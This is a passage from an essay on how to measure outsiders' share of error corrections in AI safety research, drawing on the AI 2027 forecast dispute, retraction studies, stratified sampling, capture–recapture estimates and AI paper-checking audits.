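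Johnson and titotal count as outsiders despite the bounty. A contractor has a continuing relationship with the organisation, whereas a bounty pays a stranger for a finding they already have. The browser studies also counted people paid this way as outsiders.

The authors later found another mistake themselves, in a graph they had used to publicise the forecast. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to take 15% less time than the one before, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, so the curve had the wrong shape. titotal had already shown that the graph didn't come from the model.

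| Finding | Finder | Status | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speedup calculated wrongly | titotal | Accepted | 9 months later |
| Publicised graph was not an output of the model | titotal | Accepted, though the authors thought it less important | None |
| Curve in that graph had the wrong shape | The authors | Accepted | None |

Outsiders made two of these three corrections. Weighting each correction by the number of months it moved the forecast raises their share to 100%, because the third correction, to the graph, didn't change the forecast.

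Dividing up the full 27 months is harder. Fixing the bug alone moves the median by nine months, but the other 18 can't all be credited to Johnson, because those months also include the authors' own fixes, which they say had a relatively small effect. The bug fix could also move the median by a different amount once the other problems are fixed. Since the code is public, an investigator could apply the fixes in every possible order and average the effect of each.

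A consequence measured in months also can't be compared directly with others, such as the cut of up to 20% in METR's time horizons. In a dataset of many works, the investigator would have to convert these to severity levels. Both are probably level 3, because in each case a main conclusion changed in size but survived.

### What the authors and titotal still dispute

The nine-month bug is a small part of the critique. *Response to titotal's critique* rejects most of the rest and denies that the problems add up to a bad model. In titotal's view, the model's whole structure was poorly justified, and people were basing life decisions on it.

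The main dispute is about how quickly time horizons will grow. The authors gave a large probability, 45% in Lifland's case, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months

This never exceeds 45, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within 45 months, even before the model adds any speedup from AI research. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would get there just as soon as one that could manage 15 minutes. To titotal, this was a sign that the curve needed much stronger evidence than it had. Another type of curve fitted METR's data about equally well but predicted a horizon of only a few months in 2030, when the first had already reached infinity.

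The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they expect doublings to get easier as AI becomes more capable. They also argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible with finite computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They now think they should have given such growth more than 45% weight, but they conceded that their original case for it was underdeveloped and that one argument in a footnote was wrong.

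Their argument is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that 10% was the right rate. titotal's objection is stronger on those points. The authors also agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) listed disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, since it can lead to vastly different predictions. The update thus concedes how much the assumption matters, but not that titotal was right about it.

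The dataset counts the objection to the curve as a critique because it challenges an assumption the authors stated openly. The flawed footnote can be entered as a local error. Entering every objection as a disputed correction would add a long list of outsider findings from a single article, while ignoring the article because the authors rejected most of it would leave out the nine-month bug.

### Whether a forecast belongs in the dataset

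The authors claimed that their assumptions led to a forecast of August 2027. That claim was false on the day they published it, even though nobody could have known in 2025 whether the date itself was right. A sensible rule is to include errors in how a model gets from its assumptions to its forecast, and to exclude predictions that events later contradict and forecasts that people revise because of new evidence.

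AI 2027 has produced plenty of missed predictions and changes of mind. One missed prediction was the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo also changed his mind about when coding would be fully automated. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because new AI models had done well. Neither case involves an error that someone found in the forecasting model.

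Replacing a model isn't a correction either. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the old models, in large part because it assumed smaller speedups from AI along the way. Some of that shift may be due to titotal, since the bug was in the speedup calculation and the project says the critique influenced its later work. But the project gives no figure for that influence, so the coder should record only the nine months.

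Some changes have mixed causes. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Lifland attributes a July 2025 shift in the forecast for human-level AI, from 2031 to 2033, partly to corrections to the model. In April 2025, his personal median for a superhuman coder was already 2030, later than either version of the model suggested, because he allowed for the model being wrong. Weighting corrections by their effect on the model's output therefore exaggerates how much they changed his beliefs.

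The coder also needs records that show who found each error. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* attributes several changes to "feedback" in a note dated 7 May 2025, but doesn't name anyone. A coder with only that note would mark the finders as unknown.

Correcting an error can shift a forecast a lot without making it more accurate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If that prediction is right, the faulty median of August 2027 was closer to the truth than the corrected one of November 2029, because the bug happened to offset another error in the model. A weight based on months measures how much a published result depended on the error, so the investigator should describe it that way, not as a gain in accuracy.

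### Corrections per reader and per hour

Most published work has far more outside readers than authors and colleagues, so outsiders can find most of the errors even if each of them is very unlikely to find one. Write N for the number of people in a group who read the works, and r for the average number of corrections each of them finds. Then

outsider share = (N × r for outsiders) ÷ (N × r for outsiders + N × r for insiders)

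Suppose each of the 200 works had 8 insiders, who spent an average of 20 hours checking it after publication, and 400 outside readers, who spent an average of 15 minutes. Someone who reads two of the works counts twice.

| Measure (all numbers invented) | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections found | 30 | 38 |
| Readers | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Corrections per 1,000 readers | 19 | 0.5 |
| Hours of checking | 32,000 | 20,000 |
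| Corrections per 1,000 hours | 0.9 | 1.9 |

An insider is about 40 times as likely as an outside reader to find an error, but an hour of outside checking finds twice as many errors as an hour of inside checking. Both are compatible with an outsider share of 56%. Doubling the number of similar outside readers would raise the share to 72%, even if no one got better at finding errors. Insiders may find fewer errors per hour because they removed the easy ones before publication.

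The best rate depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to hire another internal reviewer or pay outside critics needs the number of corrections per hour. A company deciding whether to publish its code would care more about the total number of corrections it can expect, which can be large even at a tiny rate per reader if there are many readers.

Readers are difficult to count, as AI 2027 shows. Nearly a million people visited the site within a few weeks, and two of them earned a bounty. That rate of one paid critic per half a million visitors probably understates how often readers find errors, because most visitors presumably came for the story and never opened the model's code. Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication and missed the speedup bug, but few of them may have looked at the code either.

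A better denominator would be the number of people who examined the code, including those who found little. *The practical value of flawed models* gives one such person's account. Its author explored the simulation and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed much of what was strange about the curve and many of the other problems titotal described. People seldom publish such accounts, so a study that asks only successful critics how long they spent will overestimate how much an hour of outside checking achieves.

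Investigators can estimate the missing effort from the number of times people copied a code repository or from a survey of researchers who work on the same topic. These estimates will be imprecise, so it makes sense to calculate the rates with both a low and a high estimate of the hours. In the invented study, outsiders' advantage per hour would disappear if they had spent about 40,000 hours checking instead of 20,000, which is only 30 minutes per reader instead of 15.

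## Correcting for the attention that prominent results receive

The hypothetical study in the last section gave every work the same 400 outside readers, but real readers concentrate on a few famous results. A safety paper that makes the news may have thousands of people looking for its mistakes, while another from the same month may have no outsider who reads past the abstract. The outsider share therefore depends partly on which works people chose to read and which the investigator searched for corrections.

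### Where attention makes a difference

A correction enters the dataset only after somebody checks the work and makes the error public. If the study counts only accepted corrections, the original authors also have to respond. Attention can raise or lower the outsider share at each of these stages.

| Stage | What could raise the outsider share | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the work | Outsiders crowd onto famous papers | Hardly anyone except the authors rereads an obscure paper; outsiders may avoid contradicting famous people |
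| Making the error public | Insiders make silent corrections | Outsiders don't bother to write up an error in a paper few people know |
| Getting a response | Authors of a famous paper feel pressure to answer critics | Authors of an obscure paper ignore the report, so a count of accepted corrections omits it |

The last two stages can bias the measured outsider share in opposite directions. Suppose outsiders and insiders each find 50 errors, so the true share is 50%. Outsiders report all of theirs publicly, but insiders announce only 30 and quietly fix the other 20. An investigator who counts every public correction gets 50 out of 80, or 63%. If the authors accept only 20 of the outsiders' reports, an investigator who counts accepted corrections adds those 20 to the insiders' 30 and gets an outsider share of 20 out of 50, or 40%.

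Mathematicians know of many errors that they never correct in public. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that such corrections remain folklore among specialists. He used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas and confirmed a mistake in five of them. One was a 2023 paper he had co-written, and he had wondered for some time about a subtle calculation in it. An outsider would have had little reason to look there. With obscure papers, the authors may be the only people who know which part to distrust, and others will hear about the mistake only if the authors mention it.

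### Famous papers get more scrutiny

Formal criticism falls more heavily on well-known papers. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected over 3,000 letters that scientists published in leading journals to criticise particular papers. They ranked each criticised paper against others in the same journal by its citations in the first three years. If critics had chosen papers at random, the average rank would have been around the 50th percentile. It was the 68th in *PNAS*, a general science journal, and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*. Editors may have contributed to this by preferring letters about influential papers, in which case some outsiders found errors in obscure papers but couldn't publish their criticisms.

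Retractions follow a similar pattern. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, compared biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar articles that were not. Retractions were most frequent among highly cited articles, but the authors' prominence made no systematic difference. This is a reason to sort works by the attention they received rather than by their authors' fame.

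Famous papers may also contain more errors. Scientific American says splashy, much-discussed papers are more likely than average to fail on further scrutiny. But *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (2021) cites research in which prominent journals were as likely as others to publish erroneous papers. In the sample that Horbach and Halffman (2018) studied in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications*, journals that select papers for their anticipated impact published 63% of the articles but had 82% of the retractions. These journals had slightly lower impact factors than the rest, so a larger readership does not easily explain their extra retractions.

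Obscure papers contain plenty of errors. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* examined 2,500 papers chosen at random from three machine-learning venues, whether or not a conference had highlighted them. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. When people checked a sample of the flags, about one in six was wrong, but the checker raised nearly five per paper, so most papers probably contain something to correct. If a search finds few corrections to obscure papers, that is probably because few people have looked for errors in them.

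AI could spread scrutiny more evenly, depending on which papers people use it to check. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study by SAI Labs that started with 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. AI agents tried to reproduce each paper's main claims. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. If people confirmed these failures, this one project would add many outside findings about already prominent papers, and the outsider share would rise even if scrutiny of the thousands of other papers had not changed.

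### Public and private reports

The best evidence on whether publicity affects what happens to an error after someone finds it comes from a blog about suspicious data in published papers, mostly in the life sciences. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) describes the blog, which Brookes ran anonymously from July to December 2012, before it had to close. Readers emailed him about problems, about three-quarters of which involved images of protein tests that appeared to be spliced or reused. Brookes confirmed the problems with forensic software and posted the evidence, covering 274 papers.

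Legal threats forced Brookes to close the site in January 2013. By then he had a backlog of 223 papers, received since November, whose problems he had confirmed but not published. The people who sent the allegations had also copied in journals, universities and funders. The backlog had therefore been through the same checks and, in principle, the same private reporting as the papers featured on the site, but it had received no publicity. Brookes then looked up what had happened to all 497 papers in the two groups by December 2013.

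| Outcome by December 2013 | Discussed publicly | Reported only privately |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 47 of 274 (17.2%) | 5 of 223 (2.2%) |
| Retracted | 16 of 274 (5.8%) | 2 of 223 (0.9%) |
| Corrected or retracted | 23% | 3.1% |
| Laboratories with at least one paper corrected or retracted | 28 of 75 (37%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

One public paper appears in both of the first two rows because the journal corrected it and later retracted it, but this double counting barely affects the total. The last row matters more because journals and universities often dealt with several papers from one laboratory together, so the 497 papers are not independent tests of publicity. Comparing laboratories instead of papers reduces the gap from about sevenfold to about fourfold.

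The design is attractive because Brookes stopped publicising papers in response to a legal threat, not because of a judgement about each paper. He argues that there was no selection bias, since he would eventually have publicised every paper. But he chose what to post first and may have started with the clearest cases. The number of suspicious images per paper was about the same in the publicised and unpublicised groups, which is mildly reassuring.

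The private papers were also almost three years older on average. Among the public papers, those that journals corrected tended to be newer, perhaps because the US Office of Research Integrity has a six-year limit on investigating allegations. The private papers also had less time to be corrected, with 11 to 13 months between the report and the end of the study, compared with up to 17 for the earliest public ones. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found a delay of 296 days between a PubPeer comment and an erratum, which suggests that a few months could matter.

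These differences probably explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. If journals had acted on the private papers at the public rate, they would have corrected or retracted about 51 of them instead of 7. A more serious problem is that Brookes could not verify that every journal had received a private report. Sometimes he had only the word of an anonymous correspondent. For those papers, the comparison may be between a public report and no report.

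The public complaints by Aquarius and colleagues led to corrections or retractions of 62 out of 231 articles, or 27%. This figure is supported by Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, who found a similar rate of editorial notices, 21.5%, on PubPeer. The 3.1% figure for private reports has no similar support and is based on seven papers.

If a similar gap exists in AI safety, it could greatly change the outsider share measured from accepted corrections. Suppose outsiders report 100 errors and insiders correct 20 of their own. If authors accept outside reports at the public rate of 23%, outsiders account for 23 of 43 accepted corrections, or 53%. At the private rate of 3%, they account for 3 of 23, or 13%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because Brookes studied how journals responded to suspected image manipulation, whereas AI safety authors mostly decide for themselves whether to correct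 an honest mistake.

Publicity may also speed up the response. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, matched retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention with ones that had attracted none, based on field, publication year, journal and the reputation of the best-known author. Journals were faster to retract articles with many mentions in the news or on X, but the difference for blogs was not statistically significant. A study with a fixed closing date would therefore record a larger share of errors as unanswered in obscure papers than in famous ones, even if authors eventually accepted the errors in both at the same rate.

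Besides getting more attention, the articles with heavy news coverage may have had problems that were quicker to resolve, which would explain part of the difference in retraction speed. Mistakes led to 61% of their retractions, compared with 32% in the matched group. Journals took an average of 783 days to retract a paper for a mistake and 1,142 days for falsification or manipulation.

### Reader comments and retraction rates

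A comment section lets outsiders easily report errors in any paper, however obscure. Horbach and Halffman surveyed journal editors and linked 361 usable replies to 833,172 articles published since 2000. Journals had retracted 670 of them. Journals that hosted reader comments on their own websites published 24.4% of the articles but 37.5% of the retracted ones.

The breakdown by field makes this much less convincing. These rates come from the counts they published.

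| Field | Retractions per 10,000 articles, journals hosting comments | Retractions per 10,000 articles, journals without direct comments |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and health sciences | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Life and earth sciences | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0 | 5.6 |

Journals that hosted comments had more retractions in biomedicine but fewer in the other four fields. In the life and earth sciences, journals that pointed readers to outside platforms such as PubPeer published about 1% of the articles but had 22 of the 67 retractions. One or two unusual journals could produce this result.

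Mathematics and computer science is the field closest to AI safety. None of its 423 articles in journals with comment sections was retracted, but this is uninformative because the field's usual rate would produce only about 0.2 retractions among that many articles. Even in biomedicine, comments may not be the cause of the higher retraction rate. Editors who welcome public criticism may also be more willing to retract papers, and Horbach and Halffman suggest that higher rates can reflect a willingness to deal with problems.

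### What "easier to retract" means

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) examines what happens after papers are retracted, though its title could suggest that it asks whether journals are more likely to retract famous papers. A retraction counted as more successful if it caused a larger drop in citations.

The researchers started from a model of how news spreads, in which each person either hasn't heard a false claim, believes it, or knows it has been retracted. People pass on news of the retraction only to those who believe the claim, because nobody else would care. If few people have heard the claim, the news soon stops spreading because there is nobody left to tell. The model therefore predicts that retractions of well-known findings will spread further.

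Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more citations afterwards, relative to their matches. The percentage drop was also generally larger for highly cited papers, although it did not differ significantly between papers with 9 to 30 citations and those with more. Highly cited papers also attracted more online attention around the time of retraction, roughly one extra mention for every five earlier citations.

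The results suggest that a correction to a famous paper leaves more traces for a coder to find. Someone who searches the web for an hour could find a dozen discussions of an error in a famous paper and miss the only comment about an error in an obscure one. The results don't show that prominence makes a correction more likely.

### Sampling and weighting

An investigator can't make people read obscure papers, but can avoid adding a further preference for famous ones. The standard method is stratified sampling, which means dividing the works into groups and sampling each group separately:

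1. Give every work on the list a prominence score from before anyone corrected it. Papers should compete with papers and forum posts with forum posts, since posts collect votes and papers collect citations.
2. Choose a cut-off, such as the top tenth, before starting the search.
3. Search all the works above the cut-off and a random sample of the rest, with the same effort per work.
4. Weight each correction by the number of works in its group divided by the number searched.
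5. Calculate the weighted outsider share as before, with these weights in place of the severity weights.

Suppose the list has 1,000 papers, and the investigator searches all 100 prominent ones and a sample of 90 from the other 900. Each correction found in the sample then counts as ten.

| Group (all numbers invented) | Papers | Searched | Corrections | By outsiders | Weight | Weighted corrections | Weighted, by outsiders |
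|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 100 | 40 | 28 | 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Others | 900 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 46 | 30 | – | 100 | 48 |

Of the 46 corrections, 30 came from outsiders, a pooled share of 65%. Weighting the corrections lowers the share to 48% (48 out of 100). The pooled share is too high for the list as a whole because prominent papers make up 10% of the list but more than half of the papers searched.

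The weighted figure is much less stable. It would fall to 38% if one of the two outsiders in the sample turned out to be an insider, and rise to 58% if one of the four insiders turned out to be an outsider. Because reclassifying any of those six corrections would move the result by ten percentage points, the coders should take particular care when checking who found them. By the measure used earlier for severity weights, the 46 corrections provide about as much information as 16 equally weighted ones.

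Sampling error is just as large. The investigator searched all the prominent papers, so only the other group could have come out differently in a new sample. If the six corrections concern six different papers, resampling that group's 90 papers gives a range of roughly 28% to 75%. The pooled share has a Wilson interval of 51% to 77%, which looks more precise but excludes the weighted estimate.

The best remedy is to search more of the obscure papers. Increasing that sample from 90 to 360 would more than halve the range for the overall share. If the budget allows only 190 papers, the investigator could search 40 prominent papers and 150 obscure ones. In this example, that would narrow the range by about a fifth, provided no paper had more than one correction. Searching every prominent paper is still worthwhile if readers want a reliable figure for prominent research in particular.

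The study should also publish the share for each group, which here is 70% for prominent papers and 33% for the rest. The 33% is based on only six corrections and has a Wilson interval of 10% to 70%, so these data are weak evidence that the groups differ. Someone deciding how to check influential results needs the share for prominent papers more than the overall share.

Weighting estimates what the investigator would have found by searching all 1,000 papers. It can't show what outsiders would have found if they had read the obscure papers as closely as the famous ones, and it doesn't include errors that nobody has reported.

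### Measuring prominence before the dispute

The prominence score has to predate the correction because a dispute can raise the score. This is most obvious on a forum, where an argument under a post adds to its comment count.

Citations are less directly affected, but they are still a problem. Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, found that papers which attracted formal comments were cited more than other papers from the same journal and year. Only about 3% of papers in *Physical Review Letters* drew a comment, yet five of them were among the journal's 16 most cited. Part of the effect is automatic, since the comment and any reply from the authors both cite the paper. Comments in that journal also appeared an average of only 13.5 months after the paper, too soon for Radicchi to tell whether citations had attracted the comments or the comments had attracted citations.

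Chen and colleagues compared citation growth in papers after they received a critical letter with growth in similar papers that had not received one. They found no significant difference in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or *Physical Review Letters*, while in a group of more specialised physics journals, citations to the criticised papers grew slightly more. Only about 10–15% of later papers that cited the criticised work also cited the letter, so most readers probably never saw it. A formal letter therefore seems to bring a paper little extra attention.

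Retractions are harder to miss than letters. Online mentions peak around the month of retraction in Memon and colleagues' data, and *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that retracting a paper can unintentionally make it more visible. Disputes in AI safety take place largely on forums and social media, so the attention they receive may be more like that given to retractions than to letters.

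The date at which attention is measured can also change what a study appears to show. Zheng and colleagues grouped retracted papers by the news coverage they received after retraction, and found that citations rose for those with a lot of coverage. Memon and colleagues grouped papers by their citations before retraction, and found that the most cited papers lost the most citations. The two studies also used different comparison groups, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But grouping by later coverage selects the retractions that drew attention, and people may well have gone on to cite those papers as cautionary examples.

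The same thing could happen with the 1,000 invented papers. Suppose the weighted totals are right, and that eight of the outsiders' corrections to obscure papers started arguments that made those papers famous. An investigator who measured prominence afterwards would put all eight in the prominent group. The outsider share for prominent papers would then be 36 out of 48, or 75% instead of 70%, and the share for the other papers would be 12 out of 52, or 23% instead of 33%. Prominence would seem to matter more than it did, and a study that covered only prominent papers would overstate the role of outsiders.

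The overall share would still be 48% as long as each correction kept the weight it had when the investigator selected the paper. But if one of the two outsider corrections in the sample of 90 made its paper famous, and the investigator moved that paper to the prominent group and changed the correction's weight to 1, the share would fall to 39 out of 91, or 43%.

A practical rule is to score every work's prominence at the same early age, such as 30 days after publication. For works corrected sooner, the investigator can use facts settled at publication, such as whether a conference had selected the paper for an oral presentation or the authors' company had announced it to the press. An early score will miss some papers that became well known later. These papers will be in the sampled group and carry a large weight, which makes the estimate of the overall share less precise but doesn't bias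 it.

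## Estimating what insiders and outsiders each miss

If a reader reports a bug on Monday, it counts as an outsider's correction even if the authors would have noticed it on Friday. The outsider share therefore doesn't measure how many errors would have survived without outsiders, or how many errors nobody has found.

To estimate what insiders and outsiders each miss, the investigator needs two lists of errors in the same works, one from each group. Each group must make its list without seeing the other's.

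### The two-list method

Ecologists use this method, which they call capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

In an invented example, insiders find 40 errors in a set of papers, outsiders find 25, and 10 errors are on both lists. Outsiders therefore found 10 of the insiders' 40 errors, or 25%. If outsiders were just as good at finding the errors that insiders missed, they found 25% of all the errors. Since they found 25, the total must be about 100:

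estimated total = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

By the same reasoning, insiders found 10 of the 25 errors that outsiders found, so they caught about 40% of all errors. The bottom-right part of the table follows from these estimates.

| All numbers invented | Outsiders found | Outsiders missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders found | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Insiders missed | 15 | 45 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
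| Total | 25 | 75 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

Outsiders found 25 errors, but insiders found 10 of those without help, so keeping this work secret from outsiders would have prevented 15 corrections. The outsider share doesn't measure this loss. If both groups had posted corrections publicly, outsiders would have been credited with 27% to 45% of the 55 errors found, depending on who reported the 10 shared ones first.

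The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared errors. With 7 shared errors instead of 10, the estimated total would be 143, and with 13 it would be 77. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. An exercise four times as large, with about 40 shared errors, would roughly halve the percentage uncertainty.

### When the lists are not independent

The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find an error whether or not insiders found it. In practice, some errors are easy and both groups notice them, while others are so subtle that both groups miss them. This makes the lists overlap too much. Here is what could happen if 40 of the 100 errors were easy and 60 were hard:

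| Errors (all numbers invented) | Total | Insiders found | Outsiders found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Hard | 60 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 25 | 16 |

The formula now gives 40 × 25 ÷ 16, or about 63 errors. The two groups found 49 between them, so the investigator would report that they missed about 14 errors when they really missed 51.

Estimating the easy and hard errors separately gives 40 and 50, for a much better total of 90. But the estimate for hard errors depends on just one error that both groups found. If they had both found two, the estimate would have been 25. Coders also have to judge how hard each error is without knowing who found it, or they may label an error easy just because both groups caught it.

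Differences in access can instead inflate the estimate. If insiders concentrate on private code and outsiders on published proofs, their lists of errors will overlap little. With only 4 shared errors, lists of 40 and 25 would give an estimated total of 250. It is therefore best to compare the groups only on errors that both had the material to find, and to report errors in private material separately.

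False alarms also inflate the estimated total, because they make a list longer without adding to the overlap. If the outsiders' list contained 25 false alarms as well as 25 real errors, the estimate would double to 200. This is a particular risk when AI is used to find errors. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged most of the published articles they were given as having "clear errors", and one flagged almost all of them. Many of those articles probably do contain an error, but a flag that doesn't identify the error can't be added to a list.

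Finally, someone has to decide whether two reports describe the same error. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared problems that AI agents found in research code with problems that users had reported on GitHub. The best agent's first ten findings matched 25.4% of the users' reports exactly, and 58.1% if closely related problems also counted. In a two-list calculation, the looser standard would cut the estimated total by more than half. Most of this ambiguity can be avoided by treating two reports as the same error only if a single fix would remove both problems, as when counting corrections.

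### Why public corrections supply only one list

Once an outsider publishes a correction, insiders can read it, so they can no longer find that error independently, and we can't know whether they would have. People also have little reason to publish an error that someone else has already reported. A dataset of public corrections will therefore contain very few errors reported by both groups, and dividing by that small number gives an estimate of total errors that is far too high.

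One way around this is for outsiders to give a dated report to a third party, who keeps it sealed for perhaps 60 days while the insiders continue checking their own work. This would show how many of the reported errors the insiders would soon have found on their own. But readers would keep relying on a wrong result in the meantime, so the delay is defensible only for minor errors.

### Parallel review before release

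If both groups check a work before publication, nobody has to leave a known error in the published version. A company could give a draft to internal and external reviewers at the same time, with the same deadline, and have them submit their lists of errors to someone outside both groups. The authors would then fix everything on either list.

Most outsiders can't see private code, so results from external reviewers who receive it would apply only to invited reviewers with the same access. Giving another external team only the material the company plans to release would show how much the extra access helps.

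*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a similar exercise that produced only one list, an audit of 36 papers before publication at STAI-X 2026. An AI agent inspected the submitted code and ran experiments to compare the output with the papers' results. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise, the authors responded, and the reviewers then judged whether each problem had been resolved. The authors' involvement prevented misunderstandings, for example when the submitted code used a different version of a comparison method from the one in the paper. To get a second list, the organisers could have asked the authors to check their own papers and submit the errors they found before seeing the audit.

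### Planted errors

Investigators can also plant known errors in copies of a paper and see who finds them. Because they know the total, they can calculate each group's success rate without assuming that the groups find errors independently. If insiders find 12 of 20 planted errors and outsiders find 8, their rates are 60% and 40%. Investigators must tell reviewers in advance that a draft may contain planted errors and make sure that none reaches the published version.

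Planted errors can also measure the value of access. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for scientific AI agents, recruited eight people to look for errors in a deliberately corrupted paper that AI agents had written. Four received the paper and its code. The other four also received saved records of the research and AI agents that could answer questions about them. The experiment was very small, and it barred the code-only group from using AI tools, so the groups differed in both material and tools. A study of outsiders should give everyone the same AI tools and vary only the material.

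The weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Changing a number in a table creates an inconsistency that a careful reader can spot, whereas a real mistake in the code can produce a table that is wrong but consistent.

### Paid audits and the ERROR project

Paying people to audit randomly chosen papers would uncover real errors without favoring papers that had already attracted suspicion. The investigator could sample prominent and obscure papers separately, then pay one insider and one outsider to check each paper without communicating. Both should be paid even if they find nothing, so that papers with few errors get the same attention as the rest.

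ERROR, a bug-bounty programme for science based at the University of Bern, comes closest to this. It launched in February 2024 with plans to review 100 influential papers over four years, mostly in psychology. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The team has applied for money to expand into AI research.

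ERROR co-founder Malte Elson reported in *The ERROR project* that ERROR had published four complete reviews by July 2025, one of which found a major error. The error affected a core conclusion of a 2018 paper on racial bias and police use of lethal force. ERROR (2025) recommended that the authors seek a correction, and one of them publicly welcomed the review. Four reviews are too few to estimate how common major errors are, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 70%.

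The sample isn't random either. ERROR chooses highly cited papers and needs the authors' consent, partly because only they can supply missing data and code. By August 2024, authors had agreed for 17 of 134 selected papers. Authors who agree may be unusually careful, or unusually confident that a particular paper is sound. The first volunteer, the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, had been at college with Elson and discussed with him which paper to submit.

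Wessel's paper is still useful because several people checked the same material. As The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* recounts, the reviewer, Russell Poldrack, examined a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature review and found minor errors. Wessel's trainees then rechecked all the studies, finding more mistakes and making some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error without catching it. According to Nature, his simulation put the chance of at least one error surviving ERROR's review at 96%. Two people copying numbers from the same confusing table may well misread it the same way, so even separate checks are not fully independent.

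### What AI audits find

An AI checker can list errors in thousands of papers, more than any human audit could cover. *To Err Is Human* reports the largest such audit of AI research, which found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second GPT-5 pass removed likely false alarms. The prompt excluded experimental design, so the audit would miss many of the errors that only the broad definition of a correction includes.

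Of the mistakes it flagged, 54% were in mathematics or formulas, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures and 5% in cross-references. Most were minor. One of the serious ones was in a proof in an ICLR 2020 paper, which compared a policy that always picks a single action with one that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof relied on a ratio of probabilities that doesn't exist in this situation, and this error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

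The study's own authors checked 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Some of the false alarms came from converting the PDF to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign from a correct formula. Combining this with the 60% of planted errors that the checker caught gives a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes:

4.66 flagged × 0.832 confirmed ÷ 0.60 caught = about 6.5 per paper

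This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as the planted ones. It also assumes that the checker's flags were as reliable in the other papers as in those 60, which the researchers had picked because the checker had flagged something potentially serious in each.

AI checkers have improved quickly. In May 2025, the best model that Son and colleagues tested found only 21.1% of the known errors in their collection, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of those errors, all in proofs or equations in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

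Part of the improvement comes from easier scoring, because the newer test accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original required a closer match. The newer models' training data may also have included the public retraction notices. Google's tool also uses web search. Zhang and Abernethy withheld it from the models they tested in 2025 in case the models found the authors' own explanations of the errors.

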